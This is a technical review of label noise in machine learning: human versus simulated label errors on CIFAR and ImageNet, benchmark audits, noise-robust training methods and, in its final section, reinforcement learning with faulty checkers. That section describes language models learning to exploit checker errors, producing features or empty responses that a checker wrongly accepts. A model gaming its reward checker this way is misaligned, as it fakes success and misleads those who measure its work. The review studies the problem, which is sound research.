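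Wrong labels can also interfere with SAM itself if it makes one move for a whole batch. Xu, Deng and Pang (2026) argue in *NCSAM* that the flipped examples tilt this move away from the direction that raises the loss on correct labels. The cancellation in ResNet-9 suggests how strong this effect can be, because the batch gradient at the balance point contains almost none of the shared direction. Xu and colleagues temporarily flip the labels of doubtful examples to estimate the gradient of wrong labels, then add a multiple of that gradient to the move. They report consistent gains over other versions of SAM. The method uses the network's own predictions to pick the doubtful examples, so it strengthens the correction only gradually during early training.

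### What random flips leave out

Planted errors fall on ordinary pictures, so flipped cats have the same average Jacobian as correctly labelled cats, which makes the two gradients equal and opposite. People mislabel pictures that are unusual or hard to see, whose Jacobians may differ from those of typical cats. The gradients from correct labels on clear pictures may then cancel little of the gradient from these wrong labels.

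Errors that follow a pattern also change the order of learning. In one perceptron experiment, 40% of the images of each digit were labelled as the next digit. After one epoch the network gave the planted label to 21% of the flipped examples, but it also gave the next digit to many correctly labelled images, and chance agreement accounts for 19 of the 21 points. The network had learned the pattern of the errors without yet memorising individual ones. Without a correction for chance, memorisation would seem to begin at epoch 2 rather than at about epoch 7. Random flips over all classes have no such pattern, so an experiment that uses only them will show the network mostly predicting the true classes early in training.

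Planted errors also make it possible to separate difficulty from mislabelling, which often occur together in real data. To check that their measure was not just picking out hard pictures, Bathula and Joshi compared memorised wrong labels with the correctly labelled pictures that had the highest loss. The wrong labels raised the effective rank by an average of 0.075 each, while the hard pictures had almost no effect. They acknowledge that loss is an imperfect measure of difficulty, and the flipped labels had fallen on easy and hard pictures alike. On CIFAR-10N, where human annotators made the errors, 94 of the 100 pictures the measure ranked highest were mislabelled, but over the whole sample it ranked a mislabelled picture above a correctly labelled one only 61% of the time.

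## Errors in real labels and how they differ from simulated ones

Researchers know which labels are wrong when they add the errors themselves, but to measure how many are wrong among labels that people gave in the ordinary course of work, they have to establish the right answers separately. They either pay people to relabel pictures whose classes are already well established, or check existing labels for mistakes.

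### Relabelling CIFAR

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel the 50,000 training pictures in each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They treated the original labels as correct. They rejected workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern but did not compare answers with the original labels, a check that would have removed honest mistakes.

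Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 picture, while one worker labelled each CIFAR-100 picture by choosing one of 20 groups and then a class within it. The published label sets combine these answers in different ways.

| Label set | How it chooses the label | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, aggregate | Majority of the three, or a random one if all differ | 9.03% |
| CIFAR-10N, random 1, 2 and 3 | One worker's answer | 17.23%, 18.12%, 17.64% |
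| CIFAR-10N, worst | A wrong answer if any of the three is wrong | 40.21% |
| CIFAR-100N | The only worker's answer | 40.20% |

An ordinary labelling project would not produce the "worst" set, because building it requires knowing which answers are wrong. The "random" sets are closest to what a project would get with one worker per picture.

The rates also show that mistakes cluster on some pictures. If every answer were wrong with probability 0.177 whatever the picture, 44% of pictures would have at least one wrong answer, and a majority vote would be wrong at most 8.3% of the time. The actual figures are 40% and 9.0%. All three workers agreed on 60.27% of the pictures and were all correct on 59.79%, so they gave the same wrong answer on about 240 pictures. If mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, this would happen on about three.

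Bunching alone does not rule out class-conditional noise, since cats may be harder to label than ships. Wei and colleagues therefore tested whether pictures of the same class share the same error pattern. Three labels are too few to estimate T(x) for a single picture, so they pooled similar pictures. They trained ResNet-34 on the correct labels and used its internal features to split each class into five clusters. The share of each observed label within a cluster estimates that cluster's row of the transition matrix. Under class-conditional noise, the five rows of a class would differ only by chance.

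For comparison, they made a simulated copy of the labels by drawing flips at random from the overall matrix T. They measured the squared distance between the human and simulated rows for each of the 50 clusters, and between pairs of simulated rows from different clusterings. They repeated this ten times with randomly altered pictures. A t-test of whether the two sets of distances had the same average gave p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶, so they rejected the hypothesis that the human label noise was class-conditional. They reached the same conclusion for CIFAR-100N.

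The ten repeats reuse the same human labels, so the distances are not independent and the p-value overstates the evidence. The rejection is still convincing because the human rows visibly differ from cluster to cluster, while the simulated rows are nearly identical. But a p-value does not measure how strongly the errors depend on the picture.

### What human mistakes look like

Most wrong labels in CIFAR-N fall in one or a few classes similar to the true one, and the rest are spread thinly over the others. Workers confuse trucks with automobiles and animals with other animals. In CIFAR-100N, about 20% of the snake and worm pictures carry the other class's label. Workers also prefer some labels to others, such as "automobile" to "truck" and "horse" to "deer". They used "man" at least 750 times and "streetcar" about 200 times, although each class has 500 pictures. For pine trees, shrews and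 streetcars, the most common label is a wrong one, so a model that fit the observed labels perfectly would get many of these pictures wrong, no matter how many it was trained on.

Within a class, labelling errors are concentrated on atypical pictures. In *Noisy Label Processing for Classification*, Li and Zhu (2024) used a network's features to measure how far each picture was from its own class, and divided this by its distance from the other classes. In the "worst" set, the error rate rose with this ratio, though it stayed below 100% even for the least typical pictures. Symmetric and asymmetric flips did not reproduce the rise. A simulator of instance-dependent noise exaggerated it, producing too few errors on typical pictures and too many on atypical ones.

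### Audits of benchmarks

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for mistakes in ten widely used test sets. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they used a model to pick out suspicious ones. Their method, confident learning, assumes class-conditional noise and estimates how many examples of each true class carry each observed label. It then flags as many examples as it estimates are mislabelled, starting with those whose label looks least plausible next to the model's best alternative. Five Mechanical Turk workers reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest sets, where they reviewed only a sample. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers chose it.

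The workers confirmed that about half of the labels the model had flagged were wrong. The estimated error rate was 0.15% for the MNIST digits, 0.54% for CIFAR-10, 5.8% for both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and 10.1% for QuickDraw, a set of sketches. The average of 3.3% is a lower bound, because nobody checked the labels that the model did not flag.

Newer audits found more label errors in ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, which researchers use as a test set. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) describes a fresh annotation, with a box around each visible object and revised class definitions. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compared it with a 2020 relabelling in which people accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed. About 11.1% of the original labels are wrong by the new annotation and 15.7% by the older one. The two agree on whether the label is right for 86% of the pictures,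 so about 6% of labels are wrong by both, 5% only by the newer and 9% only by the older. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), which covers 625 of the 1,000 classes, about 5% of the pictures have no correct ImageNet label.

In Guo's data, the typical classifier gave the same wrong answer as the label on 47% of the wrongly labelled ImageNet pictures. With 1,000 classes, such matches would almost never happen by chance, so many of the errors must be systematic and occur in the training set too. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks matched the wrong test labels more often than smaller ones did, but were less accurate on the same pictures once people had corrected the labels. An audit that checks only labels that differ from a model's predictions will miss the errors the model reproduces.

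Errors are also concentrated among the pictures that look hardest. Guo had 66 classifiers label the validation set and kept the 1,892 pictures that all of them got wrong. Of those with a clear annotation, 61% had a wrong label. Benchmarks built from pictures that earlier models failed on accumulate errors in the same way. In ImageNet-Hard, one such benchmark, none of the accepted answers was correct for 32% of the pictures taken from ImageNet.

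Language benchmarks have the same problem in their answer keys. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that many keys in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, treat percentage growth and depreciation as linear. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found a GSM8K question whose correct answer, 240, was missing from the options in a multiple-choice version. That version takes its keyed answers from GSM8K, whose answer to this question was wrong, and its other options from incorrect predictions by 60 language models.

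In *From Small to Large* (2026), a language model audited the answer keys of 612 medical questions, and a second reviewer tried to defend each flagged key. The reviewer could not successfully defend 125 of the 136 flagged keys. The resulting 20% error rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because 552 of the audited questions were ones on which the leading models disagreed or every model failed. Removing the 125 questions raised every model's score by two or three points and barely changed the models' ranking. Since the auditor was itself a language model, some flags may reflect mistakes that it shares with the models under test.

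### A wrong label or an ambiguous input

Annotators can disagree without anyone making a mistake. A 60 to 40 split between "cat" and "dog" may mean that the picture is ambiguous, or that it shows a cat and 40% of the annotators misread it.

The ImageNet label errors reported by Northcutt and colleagues include both clear mistakes and ambiguous images. Workers rejected 2,916 labels, and a majority agreed on a replacement for 1,428 of them. These clear mistakes make up 2.9% of the set, half the share that workers rejected. In another 597 cases most workers saw both the original class and the suggested one, in 293 most saw neither, and in 598 there was no majority. CIFAR-100 also has images that fit more than one class. A picture of a man holding a flatfish is usually labelled "flatfish", while workers tend to answer "man". Wei and colleagues count that answer as wrong because it differs from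 the original label.

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) separates the two cases by recording a distribution of answers, including "can't solve". One object in a set of street scenes has the soft label van 0.69, truck 0.08 and "can't solve" 0.22. For 196 cases, the paper also compares each expert reviewer's rating of "no", "maybe" or "clearly" with the reviewers' average. Individual ratings matched the average 83% of the time. Where the average was "maybe", 31 of the 159 individual ratings were "no" and 49 were "clearly".

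In language benchmarks, the ambiguity is often in the wording. One GSM8K question can be read in two ways. The answer key follows one reading, but 107 of 134 models gave answers that fit the other, which the auditors consider more natural.

Majority voting removes the bias in the gradient if annotators disagree because some of them misread the picture. If the picture is ambiguous, however, the split labels are the right target, and voting would replace a label probability of 0.6 with 1, pushing the model towards a certainty that the picture does not justify.

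### Simulating errors that depend on the input

Human labels are expensive, and their error rate is fixed once they are collected. Simulators let researchers choose the rate. Simulators differ in how they select which examples to mislabel and which wrong label to assign.

A common simulator gives each example its own flip probability and multiplies the example's features by a matrix of random numbers to get a score for each class. Classes with higher scores are more likely to be chosen as the wrong label. Similar pictures therefore get similar wrong labels, but because the matrix is random, a picture of a cat may be labelled "ship" as easily as "dog".

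Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, simulated wrong labels using a network's predictions. They trained the network on clean data, removed the true class from its predictions and rescaled the other probabilities. If the network gives a picture of a cat probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for car, a wrong label is "dog" two times in three. But they drew the chance that the label is wrong from a bell curve around the target rate, regardless of the picture, so a blurry picture of a cat is no more likely to get a wrong label than a sharp one.

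Li and Zhu use human labels for 4% of the pictures to measure how often people mislabel each class as each of the others, and how error rates rise for untypical pictures. They then add errors with roughly the same pattern to the labels of the remaining pictures.

Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, degrade images with blur, fog, frost, pixelation or other damage at three levels of severity. Four networks with different architectures classify the degraded images, and the prediction of one network, drawn at random, becomes the observed label. As contrast drops, a dog's fur and snout fade and it starts to look like a black cat. The benchmark has 45 settings for CIFAR-10, 30 for MNIST and 15 for Adult, a tabular dataset.

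To measure how much label noise depends on the input, Islam and colleagues take the distribution of labels for each example, subtract the average distribution of its class, add up the squared differences and average over all examples. Class-conditional noise scores zero, as do the scattered errors in the 300 pictures of the first section. In the blurry set, the average cat has the distribution (0.8, 0.2, 0), a sharp cat has (1, 0, 0) and a blurry one has (0.2, 0.8, 0). The squared differences add up to 0.08 for a sharp cat and 0.72 for a blurry one, and the average over all 300 pictures, including dogs and cars, is 0.10. The CIFAR-10 settings that Islam and colleagues compare in detail range from 0.07 to 0.22. An older benchmark, PL-IDN, which takes its labels from deliberately imperfect networks on clean pictures, scores between 0.09 and 0.15.

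Islam and colleagues also compared their simulated labels with CIFAR-10H, a set of about 50 human answers for each CIFAR-10 test picture. They measured total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. The distance was 0.13 for mild frost and 0.49 for severe loss of contrast, and it was smaller than PL-IDN's at all three noise levels. But people nearly always recognise an undamaged CIFAR-10 picture, so the distance mostly reflects how many simulated labels are wrong. It is within 0.04 of the error rate in every setting the paper lists for its own labels. PL-IDN's distance reaches 0.74 when 48% of its labels are wrong, more than the wrong labels can account for, so the two benchmarks' distances may not be comparable. Islam and colleagues also warn that CIFAR-10H does not show how people would label badly damaged pictures.

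### Human errors and random flips at the same rate

Wei and colleagues trained ResNet-34 on the human labels and on simulated ones with the same overall transition matrix, so any difference in results must come from which pictures are mislabelled. The table shows test accuracy in per cent. Training on clean labels with cross-entropy gave 92.9%.

| Method | One worker (17%), human | One worker (17%), simulated | Worst (40%), human | Worst (40%), simulated |
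|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 85.0 | 91.0 | 77.7 | 86.7 |
| Forward correction | 86.9 | 91.7 | 79.8 | 86.9 |
| Negative label smoothing | 90.3 | 91.6 | 83.0 | 87.0 |
| Co-teaching+ | 89.7 | 90.6 | 83.3 | 85.9 |
| CAL | 90.9 | 91.0 | 85.4 | 85.8 |
| DivideMix | 95.2 | 95.6 | 92.6 | 92.9 |

When the error rate matches that of a single worker's labels, simulated flips lower the accuracy of a network trained with cross-entropy by 2 points, while human errors lower it by 8. The human errors fall on pictures that resemble the wrong class, so the network can learn them as a pattern. Wei and colleagues also found that the network became highly confident in wrong answers for more pictures when the errors were human than when they were simulated.

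The ranking of the methods changes too. Co-teaching+ trains two networks that pick examples with small losses for each other, and CAL is a method for instance-dependent noise. Both did about the same as cross-entropy or slightly worse with simulated flips, but beat it by 5 to 8 points with human errors. DivideMix, which treats examples with high losses as unlabelled, came first in all four columns. Early-learning regularisation did slightly better with human errors than with simulated ones, although errors that follow a pattern should in principle corrupt its targets.

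On CIFAR-100N, human and simulated label errors have nearly the same effect. Training with cross-entropy gave only 1.2 points lower accuracy with human errors than with simulated ones, and some methods did slightly better with human errors.

Simulated noise that depends on the input can also reverse rankings. Islam and colleagues trained on clean CIFAR-10 images with labels from PL-IDN or from damaged copies of the images.

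| Source of the labels | Wrong labels | Input dependence | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PL-IDN, low | 10.8% | 0.088 | 84.4 | 85.6 | 69.2 |
| Mild frost | 10.1% | 0.070 | 85.0 | 86.8 | 71.9 |
| PL-IDN, high | 47.8% | 0.152 | 63.3 | 65.8 | 57.8 |
| Severe loss of contrast | 47.3% | 0.140 | 59.1 | 42.8 | 45.2 |
| Moderate pixel noise | 49.2% | 0.171 | 60.6 | 44.9 | 45.8 |

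Co-teaching, the older version of Co-teaching+, beats ordinary training on PL-IDN but falls 16 points behind it on the two badly damaged sets. The measure of input dependence does not predict this, since contrast loss scores lower on it than PL-IDN. The difference comes from which classes the wrong labels name. Pixel noise makes the labelling networks mistake many animals and vehicles for frogs, and only 24% of the pictures labelled "frog" are frogs. These wrong labels are easy to fit, so their losses are small and Co-teaching keeps them.

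DivideMix reached only 69% accuracy with 11% of labels wrong, well below ordinary training, whereas Wei and colleagues got 95% from it at a similar rate of human errors. The difference probably comes from the training set-up rather than the noise, because the lower result used fewer than half as many training pictures.

Li and Zhu found a similar confusion of causes in their own benchmark, where one robust loss reached only 58% accuracy at 20% noise. Switching to symmetric flips raised accuracy by only 2 points, but replacing the 18-layer network with a small 8-layer one raised it to 87%.

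### Medical images

Ma and colleagues compared ten methods with plain cross-entropy on seven medical image datasets, using ResNet-50 and three runs per setting. PathMNIST contains tissue images in nine classes, and they added errors to its labels. DRTiD contains retinal photographs, with labels from community health workers for training and an expert consensus for testing. In CheXpert, a program extracted the training labels from reports on chest X-rays, and eight radiologists labelled the test set. The table gives each method's best test accuracy during training, which is higher than anyone could achieve without using the test labels to choose when to stop.

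| Method | PathMNIST, 50% symmetric | PathMNIST, 50% instance-dependent | DRTiD | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 93.8 | 76.6 | 61.5 | 43.1 |
| SCE | 94.6 | 90.4 | 58.9 | 49.0 |
| Co-teaching | 92.8 | 91.9 | 48.2 | 37.2 |
| DivideMix | 95.3 | 92.3 | 53.6 | 33.6 |

SCE adds a second cross-entropy in which the label and the prediction swap roles. Under symmetric noise, the methods have similar accuracy. Instance-dependent noise at the same rate lowers cross-entropy's accuracy by 17 points, and the three specialised methods recover most of that. The difference is gone in the last epochs, because the network trained with cross-entropy has memorised both kinds of error and its accuracy is 52% and 57%.

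The methods rank differently on the clinical labels than under simulated noise. Cross-entropy at its best epoch beat all ten methods on DRTiD, and Co-teaching and DivideMix did badly on both clinical datasets. Averaged over the last five epochs, Co-teaching+ and DivideMix led under symmetric noise, while Co-teaching and the related CoDis led under instance-dependent noise. By the same average, SCE and CDR, a method that restricts which parameters may fit the labels, led under real noise.

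These sets differ in more than the type of error. In medical data a few diagnoses are common and the rest are rare, and correctly labelled examples of rare classes have high losses because the network has seen few of them. On a set of skin lesions with 20% simulated errors, Co-teaching discarded all the correct examples of two rare classes early in training and never learned to recognise them. DRTiD also has only 1,600 training images. The failures on these sets show that rankings from simulated noise do not carry over to clinical data, but they do not isolate the effect of human errors. The comparison on CIFAR-10N isolates it better because it changes only which images are mislabelled.

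### The true label is also a judgement

Each of these error rates measures how often one set of labels disagrees with another that the researchers chose to trust. The choice matters little for CIFAR-10N, because audits estimated that only 0.5% to 0.8% of the CIFAR-10 test labels are wrong, while single workers disagreed with the training labels 17% to 18% of the time. For CIFAR-100, the corresponding audit estimated that 5.8% of the test labels are wrong, so some of the 40% of labels counted as wrong in CIFAR-100N are probably right. For ImageNet, the number of images on which two careful relabellings disagree is close to or greater than the number marked wrong in either.

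More labelling does not always resolve this. Guo asked one annotator to judge pictures from several benchmarks without seeing any model's answers, and the annotator marked 28% of the pictures unclear. In the sample from ImageNet-A, a set of natural pictures that fooled an earlier classifier, 10% of the pictures the annotator could judge had a wrong label. Across the whole sample, the rate would be 7% if every unclear picture were labelled correctly and 37% if every one were labelled wrongly.

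Models also influence the reference labels. The people who relabelled ImageNet in 2020 could accept only classes that models had proposed, and the annotators of the 625 classes saw a model's 20 most likely answers. These suggestions help people remember 1,000 classes, but they also make reference labels less likely to contradict mistakes that the models share.

Even the meaning of a "true" label varies. ObjectNet is a set of photographs that paid workers took of known objects, so its labels record what was in front of the camera. In a sample of hard pictures from it, Guo's annotator disagreed with 66% of the labels that could be decided, perhaps partly because some objects are unrecognisable in the photographs. When the two disagree, the annotator is wrong if the true label is the object itself, but the dataset label is wrong if the true label is what a person can see in the picture. The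 two definitions give different values of y, and therefore different transition matrices, for the same photographs and observed labels. The choice of definition changes the bias of the training gradient but not the gradient itself.

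## Reinforcement learning with a faulty checker

The labels in the previous sections existed before training began, but language models also learn from labels that a program attaches to their own answers during training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several responses to a question, an automatic checker accepts or rejects each one, and the training step makes the accepted responses more likely. The checker may compare the final answer with an answer key, run the model's code on unit tests, or use another language model to judge the response.

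Each verdict from the checker is a binary label for an input x, which is now a question together with one response. The true label y is 1 if the response is correct, and the observed label ỹ, which serves as the reward, is 1 if the checker accepts it. So a is the chance that the checker accepts a wrong response, and b is the chance that it rejects a correct one.

### The group average removes the offset

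If errors depend only on whether the response is correct, a wrong response earns a reward of a on average, and a correct one earns 1 − b, which equals a + J. Both cases fit one formula:

average reward = a + J y.

The usual training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each response with the others that the model wrote for the same question. Let P_i be the probability that the model gives to response i. Before any rescaling, the step is the average over the group of

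(ỹ_i − group average of ỹ) ∇log P_i.

Averaging over the checker's errors turns the bracket into a + J y_i − (a + J × group average of y). The offset a is in every reward and also in the group average, so it cancels, leaving J (y_i − group average of y). The expected update is therefore the clean update multiplied by J.

Suppose four of eight responses are correct, and the checker accepts a wrong response with probability a = 0.2 and rejects a correct one with probability b = 0.1. Correct responses receive an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.2, so the group average is 0.55. Subtracting the group average leaves +0.35 for correct responses and −0.35 for wrong ones, which is 0.7 times the ±0.5 that a perfect checker would give.

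Cross-entropy training cannot remove the offset this way, because it fits the model's probability to the label. In reinforcement learning, the reward only sets how strongly each response is weighted. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities of all responses must still add up to 1. Even at a = 0.05 and b = 0.6, where the noisy Bayes classifier predicts 0 for every input, the expected reinforcement learning update keeps its correct direction and has 0.35 of its clean size.

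The offset also cancels when the error rates differ between questions, because all the responses in a group answer the same question. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) gives each question its own a and b, and therefore its own J. The offset does not cancel when the rates differ between responses to the same question.

GRPO also divides each bracket by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, so the gap between the average scores of correct and wrong responses becomes J/σ. Noise usually increases σ when a model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, which shrinks the update further. With the same a and b and a model that is right 95% of the time, the gap is 2.0 with the faulty checker and 4.6 with a perfect one. The ratio is 0.45, compared with 0.7 without the division by σ.

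### Learning, drift and reversal

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this gap to work out where training leads. In their simplest model, a question has one right and one wrong response, and the model gives the wrong one with probability m. Large groups and small steps then change m at a rate proportional to

−(J/σ) m² (1 − m)².

One factor m(1 − m) comes from averaging the update over the two responses, and the other from converting a change in the model's score into a change in probability. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction:

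- If J is positive, m falls towards zero and the model learns the right response.
- If J is zero, m drifts at random.
- If J is negative, m rises towards 1 and the model unlearns what it knew.

A faulty checker with positive J therefore only slows learning in this model. Rad and colleagues estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. The sign rule also holds when a question has many right and wrong responses. A question that the model never answers correctly stays unsolved at any J, because training can only reinforce responses that the model produces.

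The model writes new responses in every round and the checker makes new random errors on them. There are no fixed wrong labels to memorise, so the expected update describes all of training.

Rad and colleagues tested the rule by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They flipped the verdicts of the unit tests at chosen rates, trained for 1,410 steps in groups of eight responses, and ran each setting five times. The table shows the percentage of new problems the model solved at the first attempt. Before training, it solved 12.8%.

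| False-positive rate a | False-negative rate b | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

Accuracy rises when J is positive and falls when it is negative, and even a slightly negative J destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. With positive J, accuracy was still rising when training stopped, so the experiment does not show whether the noisy runs would have caught up with the clean one.

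At J = 0.3, false positives harm training more than false negatives do. Rad and colleagues connect this to their result that the error eventually shrinks as 1/t² over t steps when b = 0 and only as 1/t otherwise. But that result predicts the faster rate for the run with false positives, since its b is zero. The size of σ early in training is a more plausible explanation. A model that solves 12.8% of the problems earns a reward 4% of the time when the checker makes only false negatives and 74% of the time when it makes only false positives. The standard deviations are 0.19 and 0.44, so J/σ is 2.3 times as large with false negatives. In groups of eight, this advantage shrinks to about 25%, because most groups with false negatives contain no accepted response and contribute nothing to the update. By the same formula, J/σ is larger with false positives once the model is right more than half the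 time.

*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) also found false positives more harmful than false negatives. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained with GRPO averaged 48.4% on six benchmarks with a clean checker, 47.8% with 10% false negatives and 46.8% with 10% false positives. The formula predicts almost no difference between the two kinds of error for a model that is right about half the time, so σ may not fully explain the gap.

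### Random errors that still lower accuracy

Many training runs add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's response probabilities move away from those of the original model. Rad and colleagues show that the penalty makes m settle between 0 and 1, at a value that depends on J. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, with this penalty, random errors lower the final success rate however long training lasts.

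In their analysis, each round of training sets the odds of a correct response to the original odds multiplied by exp(J/(βσ)), where β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose β = 1 and the model starts with a success rate of 30%. With a perfect checker, σ shrinks as the model improves, so the multiplier keeps growing and the success rate approaches 100%. With a = b = 0.2, the checker still rejects a fifth of the correct responses, so σ never falls below 0.4 and the success rate settles at 59%.

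The effect of checker errors also depends on whether they affect single responses or whole groups. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each. The reward was the share of tests that the code passed. In one version, they flipped every test result for every response in a group. This reverses the sign of all the scores in the group, so if each group is flipped with probability p, the average update is 1 − 2p times the clean one.

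With whole-group flips, the average reward on 90 validation problems stayed within 1 point of the clean result of 89.0 up to a flip rate of 20%, and within 2 points at 30%. It dropped substantially at rates of 40% and above. The confidence intervals are wide. At 20%, the interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Flipping the results of individual responses lowered reward more. At a rate of 10%, the best reward during training was 86.4, compared with 89.1 for whole-group flips and 90.0 for the clean checker, although only two runs used individual flips.

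Part of the difference comes from groups in which every response is correct. A whole-group flip leaves all the rewards equal, so the group still contributes nothing to the update. If the checker rejects only one of eight correct responses, that response gets a score of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38. These scores cancel on average, but they make the updates noisier.

Tolerance also depends on the model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checker errors published up to September 2026. In one of them, Ang Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 76% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%, although J was still 0.4.

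### Error rates of real checkers

Researchers estimate a and b by comparing a checker's verdicts with more careful ones. The table combines figures from Gupta and Joshi's review with measurements from *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (Zhou, Jiang and Zhou, 2026).

| Checker | a | b | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Judging model, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
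| AceMath-7B-RM, a trained reward model for maths | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Exact text match, Qwen3-8B answering in English | 0% | 12.2% | 0.88 |
| Exact text match, Qwen3-8B answering in Japanese | 0% | 64.2% | 0.36 |

All five values of J are positive, so each checker would support learning if its errors were random. Rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers because of notation or formatting. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. Four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same correct rewordings of an answer. Judging models tend to accept too many wrong answers, though AceMath-7B-RM is an exception.

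In the last two rows, the rate depends on the input. The same checker and model have a false-negative rate of 7.3% in Chinese. Of the 308 correct Japanese responses that the checker rejected, 307 had the answer in angle brackets. The language with the highest rate differs between models (for Qwen3-4B it was English, at 34.5%), so the problem lies in how each model formats its answers.

Unit tests and logic checks err in the other direction. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports the share of wrong responses that each checker caught. Public code tests caught 82% to 91%, so a is 9% to 18%. Checks of the constraints in logic puzzles caught 35% to 56%. A model that judged its own answers to olympiad problems caught only 9% to 13%, so its J cannot exceed 0.13. That judge rarely rejected a correct response, so a measure based only on its rejections would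 make it seem excellent.

Most of these rates describe a fixed collection of responses, but the responses change during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that had no answer key and caught 68% of the wrong responses from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. They note that almost nobody has measured how the rates change during reinforcement learning itself.

### Errors the model can learn to produce

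*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares random checker errors with systematic ones, meaning errors that depend on some property of the question or the response, such as a format or a word. In supervised learning, systematic errors affect a fixed share of the inputs. Blurry pictures, for example, do not become more common when the network mislabels them. But in reinforcement learning, a language model writes the responses that the checker grades, so it can move towards those the checker wrongly accepts. An error that was rare at first can then spread to all its responses.

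Suppose a checker accepts every correct response, but also every wrong response that has a certain feature. The model is right 20% of the time, and 5% of its responses have the feature. Then a = 0.05 and J = 0.95, so the checker looks accurate. But responses with the feature always earn 1, and the others earn 0.2 on average. Training therefore favours the feature, even if all the responses that have it are wrong. Once every response has it, a is 1 and J is 0. All rewards in a group are then equal, so learning stops at whatever accuracy the model has reached.

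Egashira and colleagues tested faulty checkers on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can calculate the true answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with four responses per question, and added one kind of error at a time to a perfect checker. With the perfect checker, both models' success rates rose from about 20% to about 90%.

| Planted error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
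| Random errors on 20% or 50% of one class | Mostly a delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common maths notation | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Plateau |
| Accepts any response with a certain polite opening word | Plateau |
| Accepts any response with the name of a programming language | Collapse |

Gupta and Joshi report pass rates of 85.6% for the perfect checker, 64.3% for the opening word and 0.6% for the programming language. False negatives were less harmful because they withhold reward, so the model learns to avoid the responses that trigger them. For instance, when the checker rejected answers in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

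The two word-based errors had the same form, but the models learned different behaviour with each word. Responses with the polite opening mostly contained sound arithmetic. With the programming language, the model wrote code-like text followed by an invented result. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by the conditional advantage, which is the average score that responses with the feature would get from a perfect checker. They repeated the experiment with many short word sequences:

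- If a sequence was common at the start and had a negative conditional advantage, training collapsed.
- If it was common and had a positive one, training usually reached a plateau.
- Rare sequences with a positive conditional advantage could still spread, because they came along with correct responses, and led to a plateau.
- Rare ones with a negative conditional advantage became rarer and did little harm.

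The checker's initial error rate is a poor guide to the final result. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to a worse final result. The one-sided errors probably train the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

With the perfect checker on every tenth step, learning was delayed instead of reaching a plateau. Preventing a collapse required using the perfect checker on every second step. Even then, the model usually kept the rewarded feature and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

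Natural checkers also produce both kinds of outcome. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which training against a judging model collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly because the trained model settled on empty responses that the judge accepted. By contrast, incomplete unit tests for short Python problems raised the training reward by 8 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems, and the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, training against a judging model with 30 billion parameters gave a best reward of 87.1, compared with 70.4 for one with 4 billion, though each had a single run.

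Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the questions, responses and rewards seen in training are, in general, not enough to detect accepted errors. The reason, which resembles the problem of identifying T(x), is that a correct response and a wrongly accepted one both receive a reward of 1. The paper's correction uses audits that establish whether some responses are correct. If the correction is strong enough to outweigh the effect of the reward, it makes accepted errors less likely and correct responses more likely at the current stage of training.

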